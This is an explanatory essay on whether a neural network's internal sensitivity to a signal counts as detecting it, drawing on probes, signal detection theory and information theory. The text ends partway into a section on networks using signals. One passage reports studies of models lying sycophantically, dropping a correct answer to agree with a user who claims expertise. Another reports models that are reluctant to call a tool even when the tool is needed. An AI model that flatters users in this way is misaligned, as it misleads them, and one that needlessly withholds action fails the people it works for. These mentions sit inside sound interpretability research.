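# Does internal sensitivity to a signal in a neural network count as detecting it?

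## What it means to respond, to detect and to report, and how each is measured

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a text or an image, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Researchers can read the numbers between the layers as well as the output, and sometimes these inner numbers change with some feature of the input while the output stays the same. Whether the network has then detected the feature depends partly on experiments and partly on what "detect" means. Psychologists and neuroscientists faced the same problem much earlier, with people whose brains respond to things they deny seeing or hearing, and they developed most of the methods for handling it.

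Suppose an experimenter writes 200 short passages, 100 of which contain slightly more words about the sea than usual. The experimenter shows each passage to a language model and asks, yes or no, whether it contains an unusual number of such words. The model answers "no" all 200 times. The experimenter then compares the model's internal activations across the two sets and finds a difference reliable enough to sort most new passages correctly.

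The signal is the feature whose presence the experimenter controls, here the surplus of sea words. Internal sensitivity means that the model's activations depend statistically on the signal, as they plainly do here. People disagree about whether that counts as detection.

### From activation to answer

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) called an activation.

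Each token position also has one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer takes as input and adds to. The design reserves no part of it for any particular topic. Grammar, subject matter, tone and the beginnings of an answer all share the same few thousand numbers, so a slight surplus of sea words would show up, if at all, as a small shift in that vector.

After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. The surrounding software then either picks the most probable token or samples one, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

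A probe is a small classifier that an experimenter trains to predict a label (signal or no signal) from a network's activations. It is often only a weighted sum with a cut-off. The experimenter records activations for passages whose labels are known, trains the probe on them, and tests it on new passages. If the probe succeeds, the label can be recovered from the activations. But the probe is not part of the network. The network's own readout, the later computation that turns an internal state into an answer, may weight the same activations quite differently.

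### Four ways for an output to stay the same

"The output did not change" can mean very different things: that the sampled text was the same, that the top token was the same, that the logits were the same, or that the model behaved the same way later.

Suppose that, for a passage without the signal, "no" has a logit of 4, "yes" has a logit of 1, and every other token's logit is much lower. The gap of 3 gives "yes" a probability of about 5%. If the signal raises the logit of "yes" to 2.5, its probability rises to about 18%. An evaluator who samples one answer with the signal and one without will still see "no" both times in about 78% of such comparisons, but hundreds of samples would reveal the difference.

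If evaluators look at the top token instead, chance no longer affects the result, but they miss any change that leaves the same token on top. The top token is "no" for both passages on every repetition, even though the signal has halved the gap between "no" and "yes".

Equality of logits is a much stronger claim, because it implies that none of the signal's effect on the activations reached the logits at that position. Exact equality hardly ever occurs, since almost any edit to a passage shifts every logit a little. The evaluator therefore has to compare the shift under the signal with the shifts that irrelevant edits of the same size produce.

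A signal that leaves the logits unchanged at the moment of the answer may still affect later behaviour. When a transformer computes a new token, it can draw on activations at all the earlier positions. A trace of the sea words at the positions of the passage could therefore have no effect on the "no" but still affect a summary the user requests ten lines later. No finite test rules this out, because the evaluator has to choose which later tasks to try. The 200 identical answers in the opening case are no evidence about later behaviour and only weak evidence about logits.

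### What neuroscientists ask of a representation

Neuroscientists face a version of the same problem when they claim that a pattern of brain activity represents a face, a number or a direction of motion. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence for such claims into four relations called sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. They write s for the feature of interest, n for other features, r for the neural response and b for behaviour. In the opening case, s is the surplus of sea words, n might be the length or style of a passage, r is an activation and b is the answer.

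Their definitions use two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(s) measures how uncertain one is about s before looking at anything else. It is one bit when half the passages hold the signal. The mutual information I(s;r) is how much knowing r reduces that uncertainty.

Sensitivity is I(s;r)/H(s), the share of the uncertainty about the feature s that the response r removes. It ranges from 0, where the response gives no information about the feature, to 1, where one could infer the feature from the response without error.

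Specificity has the same numerator and a different denominator: I(s;r)/H(r). It measures how much of the response's own variation the feature accounts for. The two can differ enormously. A residual-stream vector varies with nearly every word of a passage, so its specificity to a few extra sea words should be tiny even where its sensitivity to them is high. (The exact figure means little for activations, because the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on how finely the experimenter bins it. Pohl and colleagues discuss this as an unsolved difficulty of normalisation.)

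Invariance is 1 − I(n;r|s)/H(r|s), where the bar means "given". It equals 1 if, with s held fixed, changes in other features (n) do not change the response (r). A face area that responds the same way to a face seen from the front and from the side is invariant to viewing angle.

All three depend on which other features the experimenter thought to include, as the article's toy example shows. A participant looks at apples and decides whether to eat them, while researchers look for a neural response that represents ripeness. In the variety they use, ripe apples tend to be red and unripe ones are green. The researchers find a response that rises for ripe apples and, by the formula, is highly sensitive to ripeness, but it is a response to colour. If the analysis leaves out colour, the researchers can't tell this from the numbers.

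The researchers can fix this by letting colour and ripeness vary separately, for instance by including a variety that can be green when ripe. They can then compute conditional sensitivity, I(s;r|n)/H(s|n), which here measures whether the response still distinguishes ripe from unripe among green apples. A response to colour alone scores zero. It also fails the test of invariance, because it still changes with colour when ripeness is fixed.

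The same mistake is possible with the sea passages. If the experimenter added the sea words by hand, the edited passages may be a little longer or more awkward, and a probe that sorts them may be responding to that difference instead of the sea words. Experimenters have a range of controls against this, but whichever they use, a finding of internal sensitivity is always relative to the alternatives that the experiment held fixed.

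Functionality, unlike the other three, is causal. If a response represents ripeness, Pohl and colleagues expect later processes to get their information about ripeness from it, so that the decision to eat depends on that response. Correlation with behaviour is not enough. Their apple diagram includes a brain area that is active only because activity spills over from the response that drives the decision. Activity in this area carries information about ripeness and predicts the choice to eat, but silencing the area would not change the choice.

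The strongest evidence comes from changing the internal activity directly. In a 1990 experiment, Salzman and colleagues electrically stimulated neurons that respond most strongly to one direction of motion, which made monkeys more likely to report motion in that direction. Such interventions are far easier in artificial networks, where an experimenter can delete, replace or add to any activation exactly (ablation, patching and steering).

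Decoders in neuroscience serve the same purpose as probes in work on language models, and Pohl and colleagues note a limit that applies to both: decoding gives only a lower bound on sensitivity. A decoder that beats chance on fresh data shows that the response carries some information about the feature, but a decoder may fail even when the information is present, because it is too simple or there is too little data. For the same reason, a better score for one feature than for another does not prove that the response is more sensitive to the first.

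How powerful the decoder should be depends on what the researcher wants to learn. A researcher who wants to know how much information is present has reason to use the most flexible decoder the data can support. One who wants the decoder to stand in for the brain's own reading of the signal restricts it, usually to a weighted sum, on the assumption that a single downstream neuron or layer could compute as much. The choice of decoder therefore tends to favour one answer to what counts as detection. A flexible decoder suits the view that the information only has to be present, while a simple one suits the view that the network must be able to access it.

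Mutual information about the original feature can never increase along a causal chain, a result known as the data processing inequality. The model's answer therefore cannot carry more information about the sea words than the internal states it came from, so if the answers track the signal, the activations must have carried it. The inequality does not support the reverse inference, from activations to answers. That inference looks even weaker because the passage itself contains the full signal, which makes some trace at an early layer almost certain. Similarly, researchers with sophisticated models can decode an object's category from early visual areas, long before the brain has separated category from angle and lighting.

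### Encoded, used, reportable

Saying that a network detected a signal can mean three things. The signal is encoded if an observer can decode it from the network's activity. It is used if that activity affects later computation because it carries the signal. It is reportable if the model can state the signal or answer questions about it.

Encoding corresponds to sensitivity above zero, ideally with rival features held fixed, and use corresponds to functionality. Reportability is not a separate dimension among the four. In the apple example, the participant chooses whether to eat. That choice is enough for functionality, though it requires no words and no question about ripeness. An animal or a program could likewise use a signal without being able to answer a question about it.

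A model whose answers reliably follow the signal must be using it, and a model that uses it must encode it. But a model can encode the signal without using it, or use it without giving answers that reliably follow it. In the opening case, the experimenter has shown that the model encodes the surplus of sea words, provided the probe is not reading awkwardness instead. The experimenter does not know whether the model uses it, because nobody has interfered with the activations or looked at later behaviour.

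The 200 wrong or uninformative "no" answers do not show that the signal is unreportable, because "reportable" describes an ability, and one way of asking may fail to draw on it. A person who hears a faint tone but is not quite sure may say "no" every time, yet do rather well when asked which of two intervals held the tone. Signal detection theory separates what an observer can tell apart from what the observer is willing to say.

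### Evidence and willingness to say "yes"

Psychologists who measured hearing and vision long worked with the idea that a stimulus affects the observer only when it exceeds a fixed sensory threshold. On the strict form of this view, an observer who reports a tone that was never played must be guessing, so the experimenter can subtract the guesses to get the true rate of detection.

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the early 1950s, did away with the fixed threshold. Landy introduces it in *Signal Detection Theory* with the example of a person on a foggy street at night who may or may not be hearing footsteps. Sounds, shapes and smells combine into a single quantity, the strength of the evidence that somebody is there. This strength varies even when the facts stay the same, because fog, footsteps and nerve cells all vary. The evidence is stronger on average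 when somebody is there, but sometimes it is stronger on an empty street than on an occupied one.

Over many trials, the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, one for trials with the signal and one for trials without it (noise trials). The observer sets a criterion on the evidence scale and answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds it. Two proportions describe the answers completely. The hit rate H is the share of signal trials that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of noise trials that get one. Both rates fall when the criterion moves up and rise when it moves down. The hit rate can rise while the false-alarm rate falls only if the curves move farther apart.

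*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives formulas for calculating sensitivity and response bias from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Both formulas use z, the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.02) is about −2.05.

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

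The first, d-prime (d′), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The formula adds the distance from the centre of the noise curve up to the criterion, −z(FA), to the distance from the criterion up to the centre of the signal curve, z(H). A d′ of 0 means that the observer cannot tell signal from noise. The second, c, is the criterion's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is 0 for an observer with no bias towards either answer, positive for one reluctant to say "yes" and negative for one eager to.

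The word "sensitivity" has three technical meanings. In the scheme of Pohl and colleagues, it is the share of uncertainty that an internal response removes. In signal detection theory, it usually means d′, which one can compute from an observer's answers. In medical testing, it is the hit rate, which depends on both d′ and the criterion.

A strict criterion is not necessarily a defect. Landy shows that the criterion with the best average outcome depends on how common signals are and how bad each kind of error is. It should be stricter when signals are rare and more lenient when misses are very harmful. Airport baggage screeners face both conditions, since bombs are very rare and missing one is a disaster. Training could teach a language model to use a strict criterion, a lenient one, or neither.

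Since a single pair of rates reflects a single criterion, it helps to imagine the criterion sliding along the whole scale. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every position gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. The area under it, the AUC, is 0.5 for an observer at chance and 1 for a perfect one, and it does not depend on where the observer actually put the criterion. It also has a plain reading: it is the probability that a randomly chosen signal trial yields more evidence than a randomly chosen noise trial. With Φ for the inverse of z, which turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion,

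AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

An experimenter can also measure that probability with a two-way forced choice. The observer gets one signal stimulus and one noise stimulus together and must say which is which, so they can't simply answer "no". An observer with no preference for either position picks the stimulus with more evidence for the signal, and the share of correct picks should equal the AUC.

Forced choice also supplied some of the early evidence against the fixed threshold. In 1961 Swets, Tanner and Birdsall asked observers to name their first and second choices for which of four time intervals held a faint target. On the strict threshold view, an observer whose first choice was wrong registered nothing, so the second choice among the remaining three intervals should be right a third of the time. Second choices were right more often than that, as would be expected if evidence is a matter of degree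 and the target often comes a close second.

### A worked example

In another invented set of results for the sea passages, the model says "yes" to 12 of the 100 passages with the signal and to 2 of the 100 without it.

The model is right on 110 of 200 passages, or 55%, but accuracy reflects both its sensitivity to sea words and its bias toward answering "no". An evaluator who looks only at accuracy may therefore conclude that the model barely notices sea words. The formulas separate sensitivity from bias. With z(0.12) at about −1.17 and z(0.02) at about −2.05, d′ is about 0.88 and c is about 1.61. The curves are nearly a standard deviation apart, which is modest but well above zero, and the criterion is very strict. Φ(0.88/√2) is about 0.73, so the model should pick the right passage about 73% of the time when it has to choose between two, even though it almost always answers "no" when judging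 one at a time.

Landy's formula shows how strict this criterion is. For an observer with a d′ of 0.88, a criterion at 1.61 would be best if passages without the signal were about four times as common as passages with it, or if the penalty for wrongly reporting a surplus were about four times the penalty for missing one. In the experiment, the two kinds of passage are equally common, and nobody mentioned penalties.

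Suppose a probe on the same model's activations reaches an AUC of 0.95. Inverting the formula gives d′ = √2 · z(0.95), or about 2.33. The evidence the probe recovers separates the two sets of passages more than two and a half times as widely as the evidence behind the model's answers.

| Observer | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, as it answered | 12% | 2% | 0.88 | 1.61 | 73% |
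| Model, with a neutral criterion | 67% | 33% | 0.88 | 0 | 73% |
| Probe, at the model's false-alarm rate | 61% | 2% | 2.33 | 0.89 | 95% |

The rows separate two reasons why this invented model often fails to answer "yes" when it should. Its criterion is strict, and its answers use only part of what its activations contain. Relaxing the criterion would raise hits from 12% to 67%, but it would also cause many more false alarms and would not change how well the model tells the passages apart. Giving the readout all the evidence that the probe can find, while keeping the criterion equally strict towards plain passages, would raise hits to 61% with no extra false alarms.

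The same comparison can be made with the information measure. With a neutral cut-off, the probe sorts about 88% of passages correctly, which puts the sensitivity of the activations at 0.46 or more. The model's yes-or-no answers remove only about 3% of the uncertainty, or 0.03 on the same scale. The gap between these figures exaggerates the loss of evidence, because the strict criterion alone removes much of the information the answers could have carried. The criterion does not distort the comparison of d′ values in this way.

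### What the formulas assume

The formula for d′ assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov note that equal width is the more doubtful assumption, and that a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates cannot test it. If evidence were one and a half times as variable on signal passages as on plain ones, the same 12% and 2% would imply a forced-choice score of about 56%, not the 73% calculated with equal variances. This could plausibly happen if most surplus passages left almost no trace in the model while a few left a strong one, so the 73% prediction needs to be checked.

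On the old threshold view, the traditional correction for guessing, (H − FA)/(1 − FA), implies from the same data that the signal registers on about 10% of the passages that contain it and leaves no trace on the rest. Forced choice would then come out at about 55%. A result near 73% would count against the strict threshold, but one near 55% could reflect either a true threshold or unequal widths. Only the shape of the whole ROC curve could distinguish these, because it would be straight for a threshold and bent for unequal widths.

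When a model rarely says "yes", its d′ takes a great many trials to estimate reliably, because a single false alarm can change it considerably. With 100 plain passages, one fewer false alarm would raise d′ from 0.88 to 1.15, and one more would lower it to 0.71.

Researchers have begun to apply this arithmetic to language models and have found differences that accuracy hides. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined decisions about whether to act, such as whether to call an external tool. On one tool-calling benchmark, two small openly available models, Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, reach almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64 respectively. Gemma seldom calls the tool, even where it should, while Phi calls it on most examples, including many where it should not. The models distinguish examples that need the tool from those that don't about equally well,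 but Gemma should call it more often and Phi less often, so the correction for either model would make the other worse.

A high c indicates reluctance to answer "yes" but not the reason for it, which may simply be a bias toward the word "No". Dong and colleagues tested 16 models for this bias by reversing the question, asking for example whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" now meant "go ahead". In four of the models, the reluctance was little more than a bias toward "No". The other twelve remained reluctant to act even when that meant answering "yes". The same check would be useful for the sea passages, where an evaluator could also ask whether the number of sea words is normal.

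In the opening case, where the model answered "no" all 200 times, the formulas cannot be applied because the hit and false-alarm rates are both 0 and z(0) is minus infinity. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, most researchers set d′ to 0 when both rates are 0. The most common correction for extreme rates, which replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5 divided by the number of trials, also gives a d′ of 0 here, because both sets hold 100 passages. This value is an artefact, because a model with a large d′ and an extreme criterion would give the same 200 answers as a model with a d′ of 0.

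Graded answers avoid this problem. In a rating task, the observer says how sure they are, and each step on the scale supplies one more point of the ROC curve. For a language model, the gap between the logits of "yes" and "no" serves as a very fine rating. Dong and colleagues use this gap to distinguish a model that ignores the relevant fact, and so has about the same gap in both situations, from one that gives the same answer twice but still ranks the right case higher. In the sea-passage example, an evaluator can rank all 200 passages by the gap and compute the AUC. If the AUC is well above 0.5, the signal has reached the logits, but the criterion has kept it from changing the answer. If the AUC is close to 0.5 while a probe on the activations does well, the evidence was lost or went elsewhere between the layer the probe reads and the answer.

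The evaluator can also show the model two passages and ask which has more sea words, though the model may process passages differently when comparing them than when reading one alone. Success therefore shows that the model can tell the two apart when asked to compare them. It leaves some doubt about how the model processed the single passage when it answered "no".

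## The view that carrying the information is enough

On the most permissive view of detection, the model that answered "no" 200 times had detected the surplus of sea words, because its activations differed reliably between the two sets of passages. The view's philosophical basis comes from Fred Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, which tried to explain perception and knowledge in terms of a physical notion of information. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, called information of this kind "perfectly objective". It depends on a lawful connection between a condition in the world and the state that carries the information, and it exists whether or not anyone reads it. His example, repeated in a review of the book, is a car's fuel gauge, which carries information about the tank even when nobody is in the car.

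Under Dretske's strict definition, a gauge reading carries the information that the tank is empty only if the probability of an empty tank, given the reading and whatever one already knows, is exactly 1. (Dretske calls the reading the "signal". In the sea-word case, the signal is the activation, and the surplus of sea words is the condition it carries information about.) Suppes, in *Probability and information*, objected that a probability of 1 is too much to require. The invented probe on the sea passages illustrates the problem. It sorts about 88% of them correctly, so its verdict raises the probability of a surplus from 50% to 88%, yet by Dretske's definition that verdict carries no information that there is a surplus.

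Most people who apply the idea to neural networks therefore use a weaker standard. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, counts a state as carrying information about a feature if the mutual information between them is above zero. This is only the first of Yetman's four conditions that together suffice for representation, and the other three concern what the system does with the information. Dretske also distinguished carrying information from knowing. As Jaeger (2004) explains, Dretske's account of knowledge requires a belief caused by the information.

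A defender of the permissive view can grant all this, because "detect" is a weaker word than "know". People say that a smoke alarm detects smoke without meaning that it has beliefs. If somebody cuts the wire to the siren, the current in the sensor still changes when smoke arrives. On the permissive view, the alarm still detects the smoke even though it no longer sounds.

### Movable criteria and possible actions

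Signal detection theory seems to support the same conclusion. Instructions and penalties can move the criterion for saying "yes", and in the worked example a neutral criterion would produce many more hits without any change in the model's evidence. If the model detects the surplus after the criterion moves, it seems arbitrary to say that it didn't before. There is then no principled line between an unreported internal response and a detection, because the line depends on where the criterion happens to be.

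This argument works well against anyone who equates detecting with saying "yes", but it doesn't fully support the permissive view, because moving the criterion can't give the readout the extra evidence that the probe recovered in the worked example. In an extreme case, the sea words might shift the activations only in a direction that has zero weight in the readout. A probe could then sort the passages well, but the model would say "yes" equally often to both kinds wherever the criterion was set.

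The more practical argument is that evaluators often want to know what a model could act on, and its answers to one prompt are a poor guide to that. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give the example of a rat in a maze. The texture of the walls is useless to a rat solving the maze, but becomes useful if the rat looks for a place to climb out. Whether information is useful depends on the goals an agent has or might adopt. A language model gets a new task with nearly every prompt, so an evaluator can rarely be sure that an encoded signal will stay irrelevant.

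I think this is the better of the two arguments, but "could" needs a limit. With enough further training, a model could act on almost anything in its input, including things nobody would say it detects now.

### What truth probes have found

Research on truth has contributed much to the idea that language models represent more than their outputs show. In *Discovering latent knowledge in language models without supervision* (2023), Burns and colleagues separated activations for true and false statements with a method that used no labels. Marks and Tegmark (2024) presented evidence that a single direction in activation space separates true from false statements across topics and sentence structures. In *LLMs know more than they show* (2025), Orgad and colleagues studied a different signal, the correctness of the model's own answers.

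If such a probe picks up truth, it should work on kinds of statement not seen in training. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of four small open models and tried them on nine tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on new sentences of that form from layer 4 onwards. But on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes ranked false sentences above true ones almost every time from layers 4 to 10 (AUC close to 0). A probe that picked up whether the city is in the country named, regardless of the "not", would produce this pattern. By the middle layers, the probes handled both forms.

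Probes transferred surprisingly well in some cases and poorly in others. At layer 25, a probe trained only on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" reached an average AUC of 0.96 on the statements about cities. But a probe trained on statements that count the cities in a list of two reached only 0.57 when the list had five. A probe trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82, so the information was present, but in a form the first probe had not learned to find.

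Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found something similar in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) transferred well to the others. They nearly all failed, with AUCs around 0.55, on sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one. (Some of these cases may not be lies. A model that hears a different answer from somebody with a doctorate in mathematics might have reason to change its estimate.)

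Researchers disagree about what failed transfer means. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), Azizian and colleagues found that probes for different tasks mostly point in nearly perpendicular directions, which they took as evidence against a universal truth signal. Ying and colleagues reply that the ordinary measure of angle is misleading because activations barely vary along most dimensions. When they weighted directions by how much the activations vary along them, the angle between two probes predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary measure).

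Bao and colleagues, in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), proposed that transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. But they count any AUC above chance (0.5) as successful generalisation, and an evaluator who wants to use the probe on new material needs a much higher AUC.

On balance, these tests support the claim that models encode something about truth that extends well beyond the training sentences. They give much less support for using a probe trained on one kind of falsehood to detect falsehood in general. A low score on a new kind of falsehood is weak evidence about whether the model encodes it.

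### If information is enough, the input detects everything

Anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic can determine from the string "37 + 15 = 52" whether the sum is correct. The characters therefore carry all the information about their own correctness before a network processes them. If carrying information is enough for detection, then a sheet of paper with a wrong sum on it detects the error.

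The data processing inequality implies that no layer can hold more of this information than the input does. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved that BERT, an early transformer that turns each word of a sentence into a vector, loses no information about grammar either, under the mild assumption that no two sentences ever produce the same vectors. One could then in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so they hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Even Dretske's requirement of a probability of 1 is then trivial to meet, because a full set of activations that determines the passage also determines whether it has a surplus of sea words.

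Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT. Their measurements also show that real probes are far from perfect. They compared BERT's vectors with a baseline that gives each word one fixed vector, whatever the sentence. The probes extracted more information about parts of speech from the BERT vectors in only five of eleven languages, and less in several others. In theory the BERT vectors can't contain less information than the baseline, because each one determines which word it represents, so the probes failed to extract all of it from the available data.

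Treating detection as merely carrying information has two more problems, both of which Baker and colleagues describe for representation. First, it doesn't settle what the state is about. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between objects and a bit of texture. The model's response to sea words would likewise be a response to nautical subjects and to whatever else goes with them. Second, it doesn't allow for error. Someone wearing prism glasses reaches to the wrong side of an object, yet their visual system carries as much information about the object's position as anyone else's. A detector should be capable of a false alarm, and information alone doesn't determine what would count as one.

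### Information in a usable format

The usual fix is to require that the information be in a form that something could use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) illustrates the need for this with intercepted messages in code. They carry a great deal of information, in the ordinary sense, about the enemy's plans, but they are useless to anyone who can't decode them. The paper proposes a measure called V-information, which is how much uncertainty about the label a fixed family V of predictors, such as all weighted sums, can remove.

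Usable information can increase as a network processes its input. The paper describes this as invalidating the data processing inequality, but *Data Checklist* (2024) gives a better explanation, which is that processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any new information. Usable information and mutual information are different quantities, so one can rise while the other falls.

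Under this repair, the sheet of paper with the wrong sum on it no longer counts as a detector, while a network might. In the experiments of Poulis and colleagues, a linear probe for the correctness of one-step sums had an AUC of only about 0.65 at layer 12 of 32, and did much better at later layers. Between those layers, the network turned two numbers and a proposed answer into a difference between correct and incorrect sums that a linear probe can pick out. It is natural to call this detecting the error, or at least a large part of detecting it.

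Requiring linear decodability works less well for sea words. A weighted sum of word counts, with positive weights for "harbour", "tide" and so on, would find a surplus of them in the raw text. So for some signals, linear decodability doesn't distinguish the network from its input. The relevant test compares a decoder's success on the activations with that of an equally powerful decoder on the text.

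The decoder is usually assumed to be linear because a later stage is assumed to compute only a weighted sum. Baker and colleagues point out that, for brains, this assumption may be too restrictive, since single neurons can perform nonlinear computations, and also not restrictive enough, since a neuron receives input from only some of the cells in an area. They note that the retina's output already carries the identity of an object, but in a format that takes a complicated decoder to read. The owner's brain contains such a decoder, so the retina might represent the object for its owner but not for an observer without one, much as an encrypted file represents its contents only to those with the key.

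The case for linear probes is somewhat stronger in a transformer, because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the residual stream. But the layer then applies nonlinear steps, and more layers follow. The number of layers in a probe is also not a reliable measure of how easy the information is to extract, because, as Pimentel and colleagues note, a network with a single hidden layer can represent practically any function if that layer is wide enough.

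I think the linear standard is therefore a reasonable convention with no deep principle behind it. The best reason to prefer one decoder to another is that its computation resembles what the network's later layers can do. But giving that reason means accepting part of the rival view, that detection depends on the network's own use of the signal.

### How a probe can supply the detection itself

A probe learns from labels that the experimenter provides, so it may learn to detect something that the network itself does not. The simplest way this can happen is by fitting noise. If each of the 200 sea passages has an activation of 4,096 numbers, a weighted sum can almost always sort the passages perfectly, even with shuffled labels. Success on the training passages is therefore no evidence of detection, and the probe has to be tested on new ones.

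Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from the vectors of the language model ELMo. Even on new sentences, a probe might succeed by having memorised each word's usual label. To measure this, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and kept it fixed wherever the word occurred. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

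| Probe on the first ELMo layer | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes score almost the same on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could have reached much of its 97.3% by memorising words. Its score is therefore weaker evidence that the vectors themselves encode parts of speech.

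Selectivity remains a standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents it as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context. Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation for no good reason, and that the most accurate probe always gives the best estimate of the information present. They are right if the aim is to measure bare information, but by that standard the input itself counts as a detector. A finding in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) is more awkward for selectivity. Accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the vectors came from a randomly initialised model. The control score therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe, so it can't measure only the probe's capacity to memorise.

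The control has to be adapted for whole passages. If unrelated passages are given random labels, a probe can't learn anything that applies to new passages, so its failure on the control would be uninformative. The experimenter can instead give random labels to topics or templates and put versions of each in both the training and the test set. A high score then shows that the probe can succeed by recognising templates, which the experimenter can prevent by keeping all versions of a template in the same set.

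Another check is to train a classifier on the words alone, which shows how much of the probe's score can be reached without the network. A probe on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, shows how much can be reached before the network's layers process them. Testing random directions in activation space shows how well an arbitrary weighted sum would do, which can be surprisingly well when activations vary along only a few dimensions. Training the probe on some types of the signal and testing it on others shows whether it has learned the signal in general or only the types it was trained on.

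Finally, researchers often train a probe at every layer and report the best score, which inflates the result. Suppose 28 independent probes are no better than chance on a test with 70 positive and 65 negative cases. Each AUC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.05, and the highest would be about 0.60 on average. The real inflation should be smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other. Choosing the layer on separate data avoids it altogether.

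### Baselines in a study of physics problems

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, illustrate how much the choice of baseline matters. They wrote 155 families of physics problems, each with four versions that differ in one irrelevant detail. In one family, the task is to find an object's kinetic energy, and the irrelevant detail is the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, gave the correct answer, 36 joules, whether the floor area was 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. But the log-probability of that answer was 1.03 lower at 80 square metres than at 10, a drop of nearly two thirds in probability.

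The researchers called a family sensitive if the log-probability fell by at least 0.5 in any altered version, which happened in 70 of 140 families. They then trained a linear probe to predict, from activations at the end of the prompt, which families were sensitive. The probe was therefore trained to predict a drop in the model's confidence, not the irrelevant detail itself.

| Predictor of sensitivity | AUC |
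|---|---|
| Linear probe on layer 18 | 0.760 |
| Classifier on the model's output uncertainty | 0.727 |
| Classifier on word frequencies in the prompt | 0.651 |
| Probe on the input embeddings | 0.567 |

The probe clearly outperforms the text and embedding baselines, which suggests that the network's processing contributes something the words alone do not provide. Its advantage over output uncertainty, which can be measured without access to activations, is much less certain. The difference is 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the comparison across 135 families does not establish that the probe is better. The probe's AUC of 0.760 is also the best result from 28 layers, with no adjustment for selecting the best layer. When the researchers held out whole areas of physics, the AUC was similar, at 0.750, but they could not distinguish it statistically from the results with shuffled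 labels.

Another of their probes, trained to tell which value of the irrelevant detail a prompt contained, scored 0.532, hardly better than chance. But the model's confidence changed with that value in half the families, so its activations must have carried the information somewhere, even though a simple probe at one position missed it.

### What a well-controlled probe result establishes

Suppose the sea-word probe passes all these checks. It works on passages by other writers, on vocabulary that the training passages lacked and at a layer chosen in advance, and it does not respond to length or awkwardness. It still won't beat a word counter, because counting sea words is easy. But the result can be informative if the probe reads the activation at the last token of the question. That token contains no sea words, so the network must have carried the information from the passage to the place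 where it computes the first word of its answer. With sums, a good probe result also shows that the network has computed something that an equally simple decoder can't find in the text.

Either result justifies saying that the network encodes the signal at a specified layer and position, in a form that a specified kind of decoder can read. This is a reasonable sense of "detect", and it suits an evaluator who wants to know what information a model could act on. But it doesn't establish whether any later layer uses that information. When Ying and colleagues pushed a model's activations along a truth direction that worked across all their domains, the model became slightly worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

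## The view that the network must use the signal

On a stricter view, an internal state detects a signal only if it does something in the system because it carries that signal. Dretske's example in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) of a soprano whose singing shatters a glass illustrates why the "because" matters. Her words have meaning, but the meaning plays no part in breaking the glass, since nonsense syllables at the same pitch would break it too.

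Dretske asked how the information in a state could explain what the state causes. He proposed that learning recruits indicators as causes. Suppose a state C in an animal's brain reliably occurs when a berry is ripe, and ripe berries taste good. Learning strengthens the link from C to eating because C indicates ripeness. If C had occurred at random, eating in response to it would have brought few rewards, and the link would not have strengthened. After this learning, C has the function of indicating ripeness. Engineers do something similar when they wire a thermostat's metal strip to the furnace switch because the strip's curvature indicates temperature.

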